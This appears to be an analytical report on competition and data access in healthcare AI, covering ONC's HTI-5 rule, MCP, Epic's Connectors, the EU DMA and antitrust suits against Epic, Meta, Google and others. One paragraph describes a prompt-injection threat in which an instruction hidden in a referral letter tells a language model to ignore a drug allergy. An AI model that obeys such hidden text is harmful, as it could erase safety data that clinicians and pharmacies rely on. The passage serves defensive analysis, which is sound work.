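
The ban on information blocking covers most of the information a provider uses to make decisions about a patient, which is much more than the standard data set. But for data outside that set, a vendor can often meet its duty by exporting a file, which may be good enough for a research project but too slow for a doctor about to see the patient.

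The lack of event notices matters most for monitoring. Epic's sepsis model rechecks inpatients every 15 minutes. An outside company doing the same for 500 inpatients would have to send 240,000 requests a day if it checked five kinds of data each time, and most would return nothing new. Standards for sending notices exist, such as FHIR Subscriptions, but the core certified interface does not have to include them.

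Epic must offer its certified interface to other companies on terms no less favourable than it gives itself. This does not guarantee equal access to data, because Epic's own tool, Art, works inside the record and does not need the interface. Epic could give ChatGPT and every other outside tool identical access through FHIR while Art had access to a letter that none of them could retrieve. Speed can differ too, as Stanford found with ChatEHR.

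### The changes ONC put off

In December 2025, ONC proposed narrowing the exceptions as part of HTI-5, the rule that would also end the model-card requirement. Its fact sheet gives competition as a main reason. ONC was concerned that record vendors and others were using the exceptions to keep data from competitors and other companies whose products patients and providers want.

The ONC proposal with the most direct effect on AI was to remove a condition of the infeasibility exception that currently lets a vendor refuse an outside company's request to change patient data. The condition does not apply when a hospital makes the request to a vendor that handles data on its behalf, so a hospital that wants Ambience to file notes is in a stronger position if it asks Epic directly than if Ambience does. Had the condition been removed, a vendor could still have refused a dangerous tool under the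 security exception, but it would have had to identify the danger.

ONC also proposed to remove or tighten the condition that allowed the vendor in the nursing-notes example to refuse the live feed. For negotiated deals, it wanted to clarify that the manner exception does not protect contracts that depart from market rates, contain unconscionable terms or leave the other side no room to negotiate. These changes would have helped small AI companies most, because a start-up with one product can rarely reject Epic's standard contract.

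The proposal would have expressly included automated means in the rules' definitions of "access" and "use". Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* quotes the proposed wording, "including, without limitation, autonomous AI systems". According to the National Law Review, the change would also have covered robotic process automation, in which software operates another program's screens much as a person would. An AI agent reading patient charts would then have had the same protection as a doctor reading them.

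ONC presented this as emphasizing what the law already covered, and it published new FAQ answers on automated access at about the same time. McDermott's *ASTP's HTI-5 relaxes certification criteria while tightening information blocking exceptions* concludes that the proposals and answers together would leave fewer grounds for refusing a request. The answers are weaker than a regulation, though. ONC's training slides, *Information Blocking Bootcamp 201* (2026), state that only statutes and regulations have the force of law.

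In October 2026 ONC finalised the certification changes but left the information-blocking rules as they were. The EHR Association, which represents vendors that the proposed information-blocking changes would have constrained, said ONC had taken its objections seriously and deferred those changes to allow more time for consideration. Its account leaves unclear which objections ONC found convincing. ONC may have had reasonable doubts about giving autonomous software an explicit claim to patient records, or it may have given way to the companies with the most to lose.

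healthapiguy, in *HTI-5*, a commentary on the proposal, had expected ONC to loosen the rules on what software must contain and tighten those on how vendors behave. ONC has so far done only the loosening.

### The Model Context Protocol

ONC has also taken an interest in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting AI models to data and software. A hospital or software company runs an MCP server, which provides a list of tools, describing what each one does and the information each one needs. An AI app shows this list to its model. When the model picks a tool, such as "get current medications", the app sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model.

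Without a shared standard, developers would have to build 40 custom connections to link five AI apps to eight hospital systems. With MCP, they add support for the standard once to each app and each system, or 13 times in all. MCP is therefore the kind of generic gateway that historians of infrastructure consider necessary for large networks.

MCP does not widen access by itself, since a tool that relies on a read-only FHIR interface stays read-only. Whoever runs the server also decides which tools it offers. Epic could publish a tool that retrieves laboratory results and omit one that orders a blood test, and any model using that server could then retrieve results through it but not order the test.

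In the final HTI-5 rule, ONC mentions MCP as an example of a newer standard that developers might combine with FHIR, but doesn't require anyone to use it. ONC also plans to give priority to FHIR interfaces that work faster, support more automation, offer more data and allow more than read-only access. The Cures Act's reference to successor technologies gives ONC some legal room to do this. In an HHS statement, ONC head Thomas Keane called HTI-5 a foundation for "AI-based data exchange", but outside companies cannot build a product on write access that the government only intends to require later.

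### Epic Connectors and the direction of access

Epic has also connected its own AI agents to other companies' apps. Landi (2026), in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, reports that Connectors, launched in October 2026, lets the agents retrieve information and perform tasks in those apps. Developers can connect their apps to Epic's three assistants, Art, Emmie and Penny, and to the agents that hospitals create in Agent Factory.

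If a patient asks Emmie for help getting to an appointment, Emmie could book a ride through a transport company's app without the patient opening it. The transport company would get a customer without building a separate assistant, and the hospital would get a useful service without training staff on another program. For a small company, one connection to Epic's agents could be a cheaper way to reach hospitals than dozens of separate projects.

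The company whose software the user asks first has the relationship with that user. When a doctor asks ChatGPT about a patient, ChatGPT determines what to request from Epic and how to present the answer. When the doctor asks Art instead, Epic's software determines whether to call an outside app, which one to call and how much of its reply to show. Epic can also learn from the doctor's questions, while the outside company sees only the part of the task that Art sends it.

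If two transport companies connect to Emmie, someone has to choose which one it uses by default. A hospital that controls this setting can choose by price or reliability. If Epic controls it, a company could suddenly lose most of its bookings even though its connection still works.

The information-blocking ban does little about this, because it concerns health information and has no rule on which assistant should take a user's request. Epic has to let an approved tool read standard data, but the ban does not clearly oblige it to let ChatGPT instruct Art. Most app developers could lawfully refuse Epic's agents access, but a company whose customers nearly all use Epic would find it hard to do so.

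### Europe's rules for phones

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) goes further for phones than US law does for patient records. It applies to gatekeepers, very large companies that the European Commission designates for particular services, such as Apple for iOS and Google for Android. A gatekeeper must give other companies effective access, free of charge, to the same operating-system features that its own products use. It can restrict this access only as far as strictly necessary to protect the integrity of the system, and it must justify the restriction. The Commission can fine violators up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

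The main difference from the American rules is the comparison with the gatekeeper's own products. Under a similar duty, if Epic's own assistant, Art, could prepare an order for a blood test, Epic would have to let a competing assistant that met the same safety requirements do so too.

Implementing this principle in software requires detailed instructions. In March 2025 the Commission adopted two decisions specifying how Apple must comply. One covered nine features for connected devices, including the display of iPhone notifications on other companies' watches. The other required Apple to handle developers' requests with better technical documentation and a more predictable timetable. Apple challenged the decisions in court and argued that they put users' privacy at risk.

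In January 2026 the Commission opened six-month proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. A rival assistant can already run on Android as an ordinary app, but to compete with Gemini on equal terms, it may also need to start on a spoken command, understand what is on the screen and carry out tasks in other apps. A chart assistant that has data but no place on the screen and no write access lacks very similar abilities.

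The DMA also has drawbacks. Apple delayed several features in Europe, including Apple Intelligence and iPhone mirroring on the Mac, and blamed the law. Apple had an interest in making the law unpopular, but a duty to share new features does make them more expensive to release.

The DMA also has gaps. Its separate messaging rule lets users of other services exchange messages with people on WhatsApp, but does not give rival AI assistants a place inside WhatsApp. The DMA does not cover health-record systems, so it does not help a hospital such as OLVG in Amsterdam. Another EU law, the European Health Data Space, will require those systems to exchange some data in a common format, starting with patient summaries and prescriptions in March 2029.

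### The case for restricting access

Epic has opposed some access rules on privacy grounds for years. In January 2020 it asked HHS to delay the rules implementing the information-blocking ban. Epic was also protecting its commercial position, though that did not make its privacy warning wrong. Inserro (2020) reports in *HHS Stands Behind Final Rules on Interoperability of Patient Data* that Alex Azar, then the health secretary, dismissed such objections as "scare tactics". Don Rucker, who ran ONC, accepted that privacy was a huge issue but thought most people wanted the convenience they already had on their phones.

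In January 2026 Epic and several health systems sued Health Gorilla, which runs a health data network, and firms that had obtained records through it. They alleged that firms had posed as healthcare providers treating patients and then used the records for profit, the kind of misuse Epic had warned about six years earlier. Health Gorilla denied wrongdoing. One of the defendants, GuardDog Telehealth, has since admitted sharing records improperly, Healthcare Dive reported.

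Epic had accused another defendant, SelfRx, of retrieving more than 100,000 records for financial gain. It dropped those claims in June, and SelfRx said it did not know who had taken the records, according to Olsen (2026), in *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*. This is hardly more reassuring for patients than a finding of guilt, because a network that releases records should be able to establish who received them.

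National exchange networks are vulnerable because they depend on trust. When a participant requests a patient's records and states a purpose, such as treatment, the hospital's software usually sends the records without anyone checking the claim. Strict rules against refusing requests can make hospitals and vendors slower to question a suspicious one. Olsen (2026), in *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts*, reports that ONC awarded a new contract for overseeing the data-sharing rules of TEFCA, the national framework that links these networks, as the number of records exchanged grew rapidly.

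But the lawsuit is much weaker evidence for denying a live feed or write access to an AI tool that a hospital has chosen. When UCSF Health connects ChatGPT to Epic, the hospital knows the company, has a privacy contract with it and limits each doctor to charts the doctor could already open. None of that was true of a firm posing as a clinic on a national network. The lawsuit mainly supports better checks on who joins a network and why they want records.

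Besides the risk of false identities, language models add the risk that they might follow instructions hidden in the text they read. For example, someone could hide an instruction in a referral letter telling the model to ignore a drug allergy. A tool that can only read would then give one doctor a bad summary, but one that can also write could delete the allergy from the list that every other clinician and the pharmacy rely on. A vendor therefore has good reason to require a person to approve such changes and to keep a record of each one. Epic's own agents face the same risk when they read text from an outside app through Connectors, so the same precautions should apply to them.

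Patients can also send their records outside the hospital. A new federal privacy rule makes transfers to personal health apps free and gives providers 15 days to answer requests for records, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026). A patient can therefore give a chart to a consumer AI app without the record vendor having to approve the app's business model. HIPAA usually does not protect the data once the app has it, so the patient relies on the app's privacy policy and general consumer law.

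### Whether access rules have changed competition

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of the information-blocking ban on competition in healthcare AI. The ban took effect nationwide at once, so researchers have no similar hospitals outside it to use as a comparison group. Generative AI then arrived within two years and changed what hospitals wanted to buy.

In a study published in 2024, Wesley Barker and colleagues surveyed 141 digital health companies about their connections to record systems. Nearly three-quarters had used a standard interface, but almost half described high fees as a substantial barrier, and about two-fifths lacked realistic data for testing. Standard interfaces had evidently become common without removing the commercial obstacles. However, the companies had an interest in complaining about fees, and those that had given up before building a product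 would be hard to survey.

Banking offers better evidence because countries adopted data-access rules at different times. Open banking lets customers instruct their bank to share account data with another company. Tania Babina and colleagues found that, across countries, investment in financial start-ups rose after governments adopted these policies. In British data, small businesses also formed new borrowing relationships with such start-ups. Easier access to data can thus bring in competitors. But a company that summarises medical charts still has to reach the doctor during a visit, while a lender with someone's account history can make an offer in its own app.

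Epic's share of acute-care hospitals grew from about 31% at the end of 2020, a few months before the ban took effect, to 43.7% five years later, according to KLAS. This growth doesn't necessarily mean the ban failed. Hospitals may find Epic more attractive when they can add outside AI to it, so rules that help Ambience or Abridge compete with Art can also help Epic sell its record system.

If ONC eventually removes the condition on write access, researchers could better test whether limited write access had been holding competitors back. They could track outside companies' share of tasks that require changing the record, such as preparing orders, and their share of tasks that only require reading it, before and after the rule change. A rise in only the first share would be good evidence that limited write access had been a barrier.

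## Antitrust cases and market outcomes

A company that cannot get the access it wants under the information-blocking rules can turn to antitrust law. Two health technology companies and the state of Texas have sued Epic since 2024, and none of their cases appears to have reached trial. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, and a judge who refuses to dismiss it has decided only that the alleged conduct, if it happened, could be illegal. Courts usually make findings about what happened later, after both sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses under oath.

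### Particle Health and records for insurers

Particle Health, a New York start-up, sued Epic in September 2024 over software that lets health insurers retrieve patients' records in bulk. Epic launched its version, the Payer Platform, in 2021, and in 2023 Particle began selling to insurers that also provide treatment. This software is not generative AI, but a company selling chart summaries would be in the same position if its main competitor also controlled the records.

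According to federal judge Naomi Reice Buchwald's ruling in *Particle Health Inc. v. Epic Systems Corp* (2025), Epic stopped answering record requests from 34 of Particle's customers, about a fifth of the total, in March 2024. It also filed a complaint with Carequality, which runs a framework for exchanging records. Epic said that some customers had claimed to need records for treatment but wanted them for other purposes.

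According to Particle, Epic at first blamed a technical problem. Particle also alleges that Epic slowed its approval of new Particle customers from less than two days to more than a month in many cases. Epic required those customers to acknowledge that it offered other ways to retrieve the records. Particle says it then met barely a third of its earlier projections.

Carequality investigated for about five months. Its decision of October 2024 is the nearest thing in the case to independent findings.

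| Question | What Carequality found |
|---|---|
| Did the three customers in the dispute misstate why they wanted records? | Two did, and Carequality barred them for 12 months. The third could continue after giving assurances. |
| Did Particle hide who was making the requests? | No |
| Did Particle vet its customers properly? | Its process was "relatively robust" but had missed false information, so Carequality supervised it for six months. |
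| Did Epic treat Particle differently from similar companies? | No |
| Did Epic have clear criteria for deciding who was providing treatment? | No. Epic had to write some, and to process new entries within two weeks for the next six months. |

Epic was therefore right about two customers, but it had cut off 34. One was XCures, a healthcare analytics company. Particle alleges that Epic promised to restore XCures' access only if XCures left Particle. XCures moved to another intermediary, Kno2, in June 2024, and Epic reconnected it shortly afterwards. If Epic's concern was how XCures used the records, changing intermediaries would not obviously have solved it, unless Kno2 checked its customers more carefully than Particle did.

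But XCures is not an insurer, and Buchwald noted that the claim about its contract had no bearing on the antitrust case. Most of the 34 customers were not insurers either. Losing them could still have weakened Particle in the insurance market if Particle needed their fees to cover its fixed costs, which is how exclusion works in Whinston's model.

Epic says it acted to protect patients' privacy. Buchwald called this "highly persuasive" but could not choose between two plausible accounts before seeing evidence. In September 2025 she allowed three monopoly claims and the claim over the XCures contract to proceed. She dismissed the other five claims, including conspiracy and defamation (Schulz, 2025).

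### Why the market definition decides so much

Under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, a company monopolises a market if it has monopoly power there and gained or kept that power by means other than a better product. The plaintiff must first define the market. In its complaint, Particle Health (2024) describes markets for record software, for supplying records and for payer platforms. It says that it competes with Epic in the payer platform market and that Epic's share of that market is above 90%.

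A common test of a proposed market is whether a company that controlled every product in it could profitably raise prices slightly, often by 5%. Suppose, with invented figures, that a payer platform charges $5 a record and retrieval by fax costs $20. No insurer would go back to fax if the platform price rose to $5.25, so payer platforms pass the test. But if other record software could do the job for $5.10, many insurers would switch to it, and the market would have to include it too. Epic's share of that wider market might be far below 90%.

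Buchwald accepted Particle's market definition for now, but she clearly had doubts. The two companies could not agree on whether Epic's product retrieves records in bulk for treatment, a disagreement she called "frustrating". She limited the first round of evidence to who counts as an insurer, what the two products do and what alternatives exist. The health-data specialist Brendan Keeler wrote that the case depends entirely on market definition for now, in a post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Particle Health's antitrust lawsuit against Epic moves forward*.

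The companies then argued over how to gather that evidence. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic, Particle Health spar over scope of discovery in antitrust lawsuit*, Epic wanted to finish discovery on the three questions first, expecting the judge to dismiss the case once she had the answers, while Particle wanted wider discovery at the same time. Keeler (2025) still described discovery as "deadlocked" at the end of December 2025.

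### CureIS and the Texas attorney general

CureIS Healthcare sued Epic in a federal court in California in May 2025, alleging that Epic restricted CureIS's access to data and interfered with its customers to remove it from the market for "managed-care middleware". CureIS (2025) describes its products as software that automates work such as enrolling members and processing claims, especially for government programmes. The software has to exchange data with hospitals' record and billing systems. The Sequoia Project's *CureIS Healthcare Inc. vs. Epic Systems Corporation* summarises the case and lists it as pending.

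Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawsuit* quotes CureIS as alleging a "multi-prong scheme to destroy" its business. Epic told HIT Consultant that it looked forward to "setting the record straight in court". CureIS has been in business since 2006, so it should have years of sales figures from before the alleged conduct. A court could learn more from those figures than from a new entrant's missed projections.

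Texas sued Epic in state court in December 2025. Its attorney general, Ken Paxton, accuses the company of monopolising record software itself, a much larger market than the one in either private suit. According to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, Texas alleges that Epic delayed or denied competitors' access to records, charged customers penalty fees for switching to competing applications, and made agreements with other employers that limited where Epic's staff could work. Texas also alleges that Epic held customers' data "hostage" if they worked with a competitor, according to LegalReader's *Texas Files Lawsuit Accusing WI-Based Epic Systems of Operating Illegal Monopoly* (2025).

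A separate claim concerns parents' access to their children's records. Epic replied that healthcare providers make those access decisions, Medical Economics (2025) reported.

The allegation about penalty fees matters most for AI, because such fees would let a record vendor raise a hospital's cost of integrating an outside summary tool. If Texas can produce the contracts, a court could check the fees without judging Epic's motives.

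The Texas Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues Major Medical Record Database for Gatekeeping Data* puts the number of patient records in Epic's software at more than 325 million, which it equates to 90% of US citizens. Texas relies on this figure to show Epic's power, but it is not a market share, because a patient who has visited both an Epic hospital and an Oracle clinic counts towards both companies' totals. Epic made this point when Particle used a similar figure of 81%. Epic has 43.7% of acute-care hospitals and 56.9% of beds. American courts rarely infer monopoly power from a share below half, so Texas may need to define a narrower market, such as large health systems, or prove Epic's power directly.

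Regulatory Oversight's *Texas Takes Aim at Epic Systems in Sweeping Challenge to EHR Data Control* (2025), a law firm's commentary, sums up the state's theory as "Control the Data, Control the Market". Texas has a large advantage over the private plaintiffs in proving this theory because it used a civil investigative demand to require documents from Epic before suing. Keeler, who reported that Epic was trying to keep this material sealed, thought its release could help Particle and CureIS. Texas and Epic agreed that Epic would have until 20 January 2026 to respond to the suit. The Sequoia Project's *Texas v. Epic Systems Corporation* lists the case as pending.

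### AI scribes before and after Epic's entry

Outside companies built the market for AI scribes before Epic had a product. In August 2023, Abridge became the first company in Epic's partnership programme, which let it put notes in the chart. Investors valued Abridge at $850 million in February 2024 and $5.3 billion in June 2025. Menlo Ventures estimated in late 2025 that Microsoft had 33% of the American market, Abridge 30% and Ambience 13%. Menlo is an investment firm, but its estimates are consistent with the hospital survey, in which outside companies supplied most generative AI.

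Up to that point, Epic's control of the record had not stopped outside companies from growing. It had arguably helped Abridge, since other start-ups had to sell their scribes without a connection developed jointly with Epic. A selective partner programme can therefore affect competition among outside companies as well as between them and Epic.

Epic announced its own AI scribe in August 2025 and released it, as AI Charting, in February 2026. According to The Health Care Blog, Epic said at the August event that it was working on more than 200 AI applications and planned to release many of them in 2026 or later. An early announcement can reduce rivals' sales before the product exists, because a hospital may wait a year for a feature from its current vendor. It can also keep hospitals from buying something they will soon get anyway. Nobody outside the hospitals knows how many postponed a purchase.

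Microsoft's figures give a first indication of what happened next. Quarterly use of its healthcare AI doubled in the year to June 2026, an average increase of about 19% a quarter, but grew by only about 7% in the next quarter. Some hospitals may have chosen AI Charting instead, but doctors also see fewer patients in the summer, and many of the keenest hospitals already had a scribe. Microsoft also supplies technology for Epic's scribe, so Microsoft's total may include some of Epic's customers.

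Customer losses would probably take longer to appear. Suppose an outside company has 100 hospitals on three-year contracts, and about 33 come up for renewal each year. If a third of those move to AI Charting, the company loses 11 hospitals. If it also signs 20 new ones, it can report 9% growth in customers despite losing a third of those up for renewal. To measure Epic's effect, researchers would need renewal rates at Epic hospitals and at hospitals with other record systems. Neither Abridge nor Ambience appears to publish these rates.

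### Prices and survival among scribe companies

Hospitals negotiate most scribe prices privately, so there is little public evidence on whether Epic's entry has lowered them. Companies that control no patient records were already putting pressure on prices. Doximity, a professional network for doctors, has offered its members a free scribe since July 2025. A fall in prices in 2026 would therefore not by itself show that Epic was undercutting rivals to drive them out.

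The scribe trials give a rough idea of how much more a better product is worth. In the Duke trial, clinicians spent 3.19 fewer minutes a day on notes with one product than with the other. Over 220 working days, that saves nearly 12 hours per clinician, worth about $1,750 a year if the hospital values a clinician's hour at $150. Given the trial's margin of error, the value could be anywhere from about $800 to $2,700. If a native scribe were the slower product but cost $2,000 a year less per clinician, a hospital could sensibly choose it without any pressure from the vendor.

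Few scribe companies have left the market so far, and the best-documented exit happened before Epic had a scribe. Augmedix, a publicly traded company, warned in 2024 that health systems were delaying purchases while they evaluated a growing number of AI products. The health technology company Commure bought it later that year for about $139 million. Augmedix had relied heavily on human scribes, and competition from newer AI seems enough to explain its trouble.

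In September, *What it takes for an AI startup to survive* (Bruce, 2026) covered a Mass General Brigham forum where hospital leaders and technology executives debated the future of such companies, including what makes a start-up defensible against Epic and Microsoft. Their views are informed predictions, as are investors' valuations. Investors valued Abridge at $5.3 billion two months before Epic announced a competing product, so that valuation is poor evidence of how well Abridge can withstand one.

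### Oracle's offer to Epic hospitals

In an October 2026 keynote, Oracle chairman Larry Ellison pitched Oracle Health's AI modules to hospitals that already run Epic, arguing that "Maybe ours is better" (Bruce, 2026, *Larry Ellison's AI pitch to Epic hospitals*). Oracle, which also sells health record systems, lost a net 56 hospitals in 2025. Selling AI separately would let it earn money from hospitals that use a rival's records.

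Oracle's pitch does not show that any Epic hospital will buy its AI. If some do, their experience will be an unusually informative test of Carlton and Waldman's theory, which predicts that a platform vendor will be most wary of an add-on seller that could replace the platform. Oracle already sells a complete record system, so a hospital pleased with Oracle's AI might consider Oracle's records when its Epic contract ends.

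Epic has less reason to fear Abridge, which sells no record system, than Oracle, which does. If both companies' tools met the same safety requirements but only Abridge's could write in the chart, patient safety would be a weak explanation for the difference. If Epic gave Oracle the same connection, that would count against the theory that Epic uses access to protect its main product. The comparison would need two products that do similar work, since a tool that places orders is riskier than one that drafts notes.

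### Meta and rival chatbots in WhatsApp

WhatsApp is a clearer example of a platform closing a route that competitors were already using. Companies can answer customers through WhatsApp's business service, and OpenAI had used it to offer ChatGPT. In October 2025, Meta changed the service's terms to exclude general-purpose chatbots from January 2026. An airline could still use AI to answer questions about flights, but OpenAI had to withdraw ChatGPT, while Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained available on WhatsApp.

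After the European Commission began investigating, Meta offered to readmit rival AI chatbots to WhatsApp for a fee. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore access while the investigation continued (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors", but gave no figures. A fee of 5 cents a reply, for example, would cost a chatbot's maker about €15 a month for a user who received ten replies a day, and most people use chatbots without paying.

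Stan (2026) reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days* that Meta had five days to comply. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first, and Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal and objected that the Commission was giving OpenAI and other very large companies free use of a service that many European businesses pay for.

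Meta's argument that technical pressures justified excluding rivals from WhatsApp has some force, since chatbots generate far more messages than an ordinary shop and someone has to pay for the computers. The Commission rejected it, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, along with the arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that the fees had restored meaningful access. A charge based on the cost of carrying the messages would have been easier for Meta to defend than a ban.

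The order is interim, so the Commission has not yet found that Meta broke the law. It acted early because it thought companies might have to leave the market before the investigation ended. OpenAI was in little danger of this. It had reported more than 50 million ChatGPT users on WhatsApp, but ChatGPT kept growing after it left and now has about 1.2 billion weekly users outside WhatsApp. A start-up that had found most of its users through WhatsApp would have been at much greater risk.

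### Google's payments to distribute Gemini

Google's search case shows how a court can limit contracts for distributing an AI product before that product dominates its market. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. Google had paid companies such as Apple and Samsung to make its search engine the default on their devices. Mehta also extended the remedies to the Gemini app because Google could have used the same methods to distribute it.

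An executive testified at the remedies hearing in April 2025 that Google had been paying Samsung every month since January to install Gemini on its phones, under a contract lasting at least two years. Because this was sworn testimony about an actual deal, it is stronger evidence than anything yet public about Epic's contracts.

Mehta's September 2025 decision bars Google from making exclusive deals for Gemini and from requiring phone companies to distribute Gemini as a condition of getting the Play Store. Google can still pay for a place on the phone, as long as the phone company is free to offer rivals too. In December 2025 Mehta limited default agreements to one year. Phone companies can therefore reconsider every year, though Google can afford to outbid most AI developers each time.

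Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed the next month. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, which covers a later ruling in a different Google case, reports that the federal antitrust agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies. A court that finds Epic liable would probably also prefer ordering changes in its conduct, such as equal access for outside tools, to separating its AI business from its record software.

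### Slack's limits on outside AI

In May 2025 Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, used contract terms and technical limits to bar outside companies from copying its data in bulk or using it to train language models. This affected Glean, which sells a search assistant that indexes a company's documents and messages. Slack also sells its own AI search.

Slack cut the limit on message history requests from new commercial apps outside its marketplace to one a minute, with at most 15 messages per request. At that rate an app can read 21,600 messages a day, so copying an archive of a million messages would take about 46 days. Tools that companies build for internal use kept the old, much higher limits.

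Slack later offered a search connection that lets an outside AI look up messages when a user asks a question. This protects privacy better than an index, because the outside company doesn't have to keep a copy of everyone's messages. But it also means that Slack's software selects the relevant messages. Glean can no longer apply its own ranking to the whole archive, and that ranking is much of what its customers pay for.

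No court or regulator appears to have ruled on these limits. Glean announced in December 2025 that its annual recurring revenue had passed $200 million, twice its level at the start of the year. It connects to many other workplace software products, so losing part of one source did not stop its growth. An AI company that works only with patient charts has no comparable alternative source at a hospital that uses Epic.

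Slack itself complained to the European Commission in 2020 that Microsoft was bundling Teams with Office. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to sell versions of its office suites without Teams for €1 to €8 less per user per month, depending on the suite. There is no equivalent public price for Epic's software without its AI, so hospitals that decline the AI cannot compare public prices to see whether they are paying for it anyway.

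### ChatGPT users against Microsoft

ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in California in October 2025, alleging that it had required OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud, and that this limited OpenAI's supply of computing power and raised the price of ChatGPT. In 2026 the judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the case to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

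The court dismissed the case without trying the facts, so the dismissal does not establish that the cloud arrangement was harmless. It also has little bearing on Epic, because the subscribers objected to a restriction on OpenAI's computing supply, not to a limit on where ChatGPT could appear. OpenAI has since become less dependent on Microsoft, and Amazon now also sells access to OpenAI's models.

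### How the outcomes compare with the predictions

If native features win mainly because they take less work to connect, outside companies' access should improve with time. If platforms are excluding rivals, access should become more restricted or more expensive once a platform has its own product.

| Dispute or market | Evidence so far | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| AI scribes in Epic | Abridge grew quickly through an Epic connection; public evidence on renewals and prices after February 2026 is missing | Efficient integration until Epic's entry, unclear since |
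| Particle Health | Epic cut off 34 customers three years after launching its own product; Carequality confirmed misuse by two | Both, with the main facts still in dispute |
| CureIS and Texas | Allegations of restricted data and penalty fees, without findings | Neither yet |
| WhatsApp | Meta barred rivals, then charged them, while its own assistant stayed | Exclusion, subject to the final decision |
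| Gemini | Google paid for placement; the court barred exclusive deals | Exclusion in search, untested for AI |
| Slack | Access to archives tightened after Slack had its own AI; live search opened later | Exclusion in part, with a credible privacy reason |

WhatsApp is the clearest example of the predicted exclusion, because it carried ChatGPT until the rules changed and the timing is public. Slack is a less clear case, because giving several outside companies a permanent copy of every workplace conversation would create a real risk.

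Epic helped Abridge connect to its platform but cut off many of Particle's customers, so the platform is neither simply open nor simply closed. Abridge reads charts and writes notes for hospitals that hire it, whereas Particle supplied records to outside organisations, where misuse is harder to detect. Both companies now compete with Epic, but only Particle did when the dispute began. Either privacy concerns or a wish to limit competition would therefore have led Epic to treat Particle more strictly.

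### Why lawsuits are a poor sample

Court cases can uncover information that surveys cannot. The witness who testified about Samsung's contract had to answer questions, and Texas could demand documents that Epic would never have given a researcher. If the cases against Epic reach trial, emails and contracts may show whether Epic changed its access rules because of security reports or sales forecasts.

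But lawsuits are poor evidence of how common such conduct is. Two private companies have brought the cases described here. If both suits have merit and one in two mistreated companies sues, Epic has mistreated about four companies. If only one in 100 sues, the number is about 200. If neither suit has merit, the two filings provide almost no evidence of how many other companies Epic has harmed.

Cases that end in a judgment are not representative of all disputes. In a 1984 paper, the legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein argued that the two sides tend to settle when the likely result is clear, which leaves courts with a disproportionate number of close cases. For example, a vendor might quickly settle with the company it had treated worst, on confidential terms, and the public would see only the more doubtful claims against it.

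Legal costs and dependence on the defendant affect who sues. An antitrust case can cost millions of dollars and last for years, so a small start-up may close before it can bring one. A larger company that still needs Epic's cooperation may decide that suing is too risky. In June 2024, three months before Particle sued Epic, one prospective customer told Particle it was ending their talks because the dispute with Epic presented "too much of a risk".
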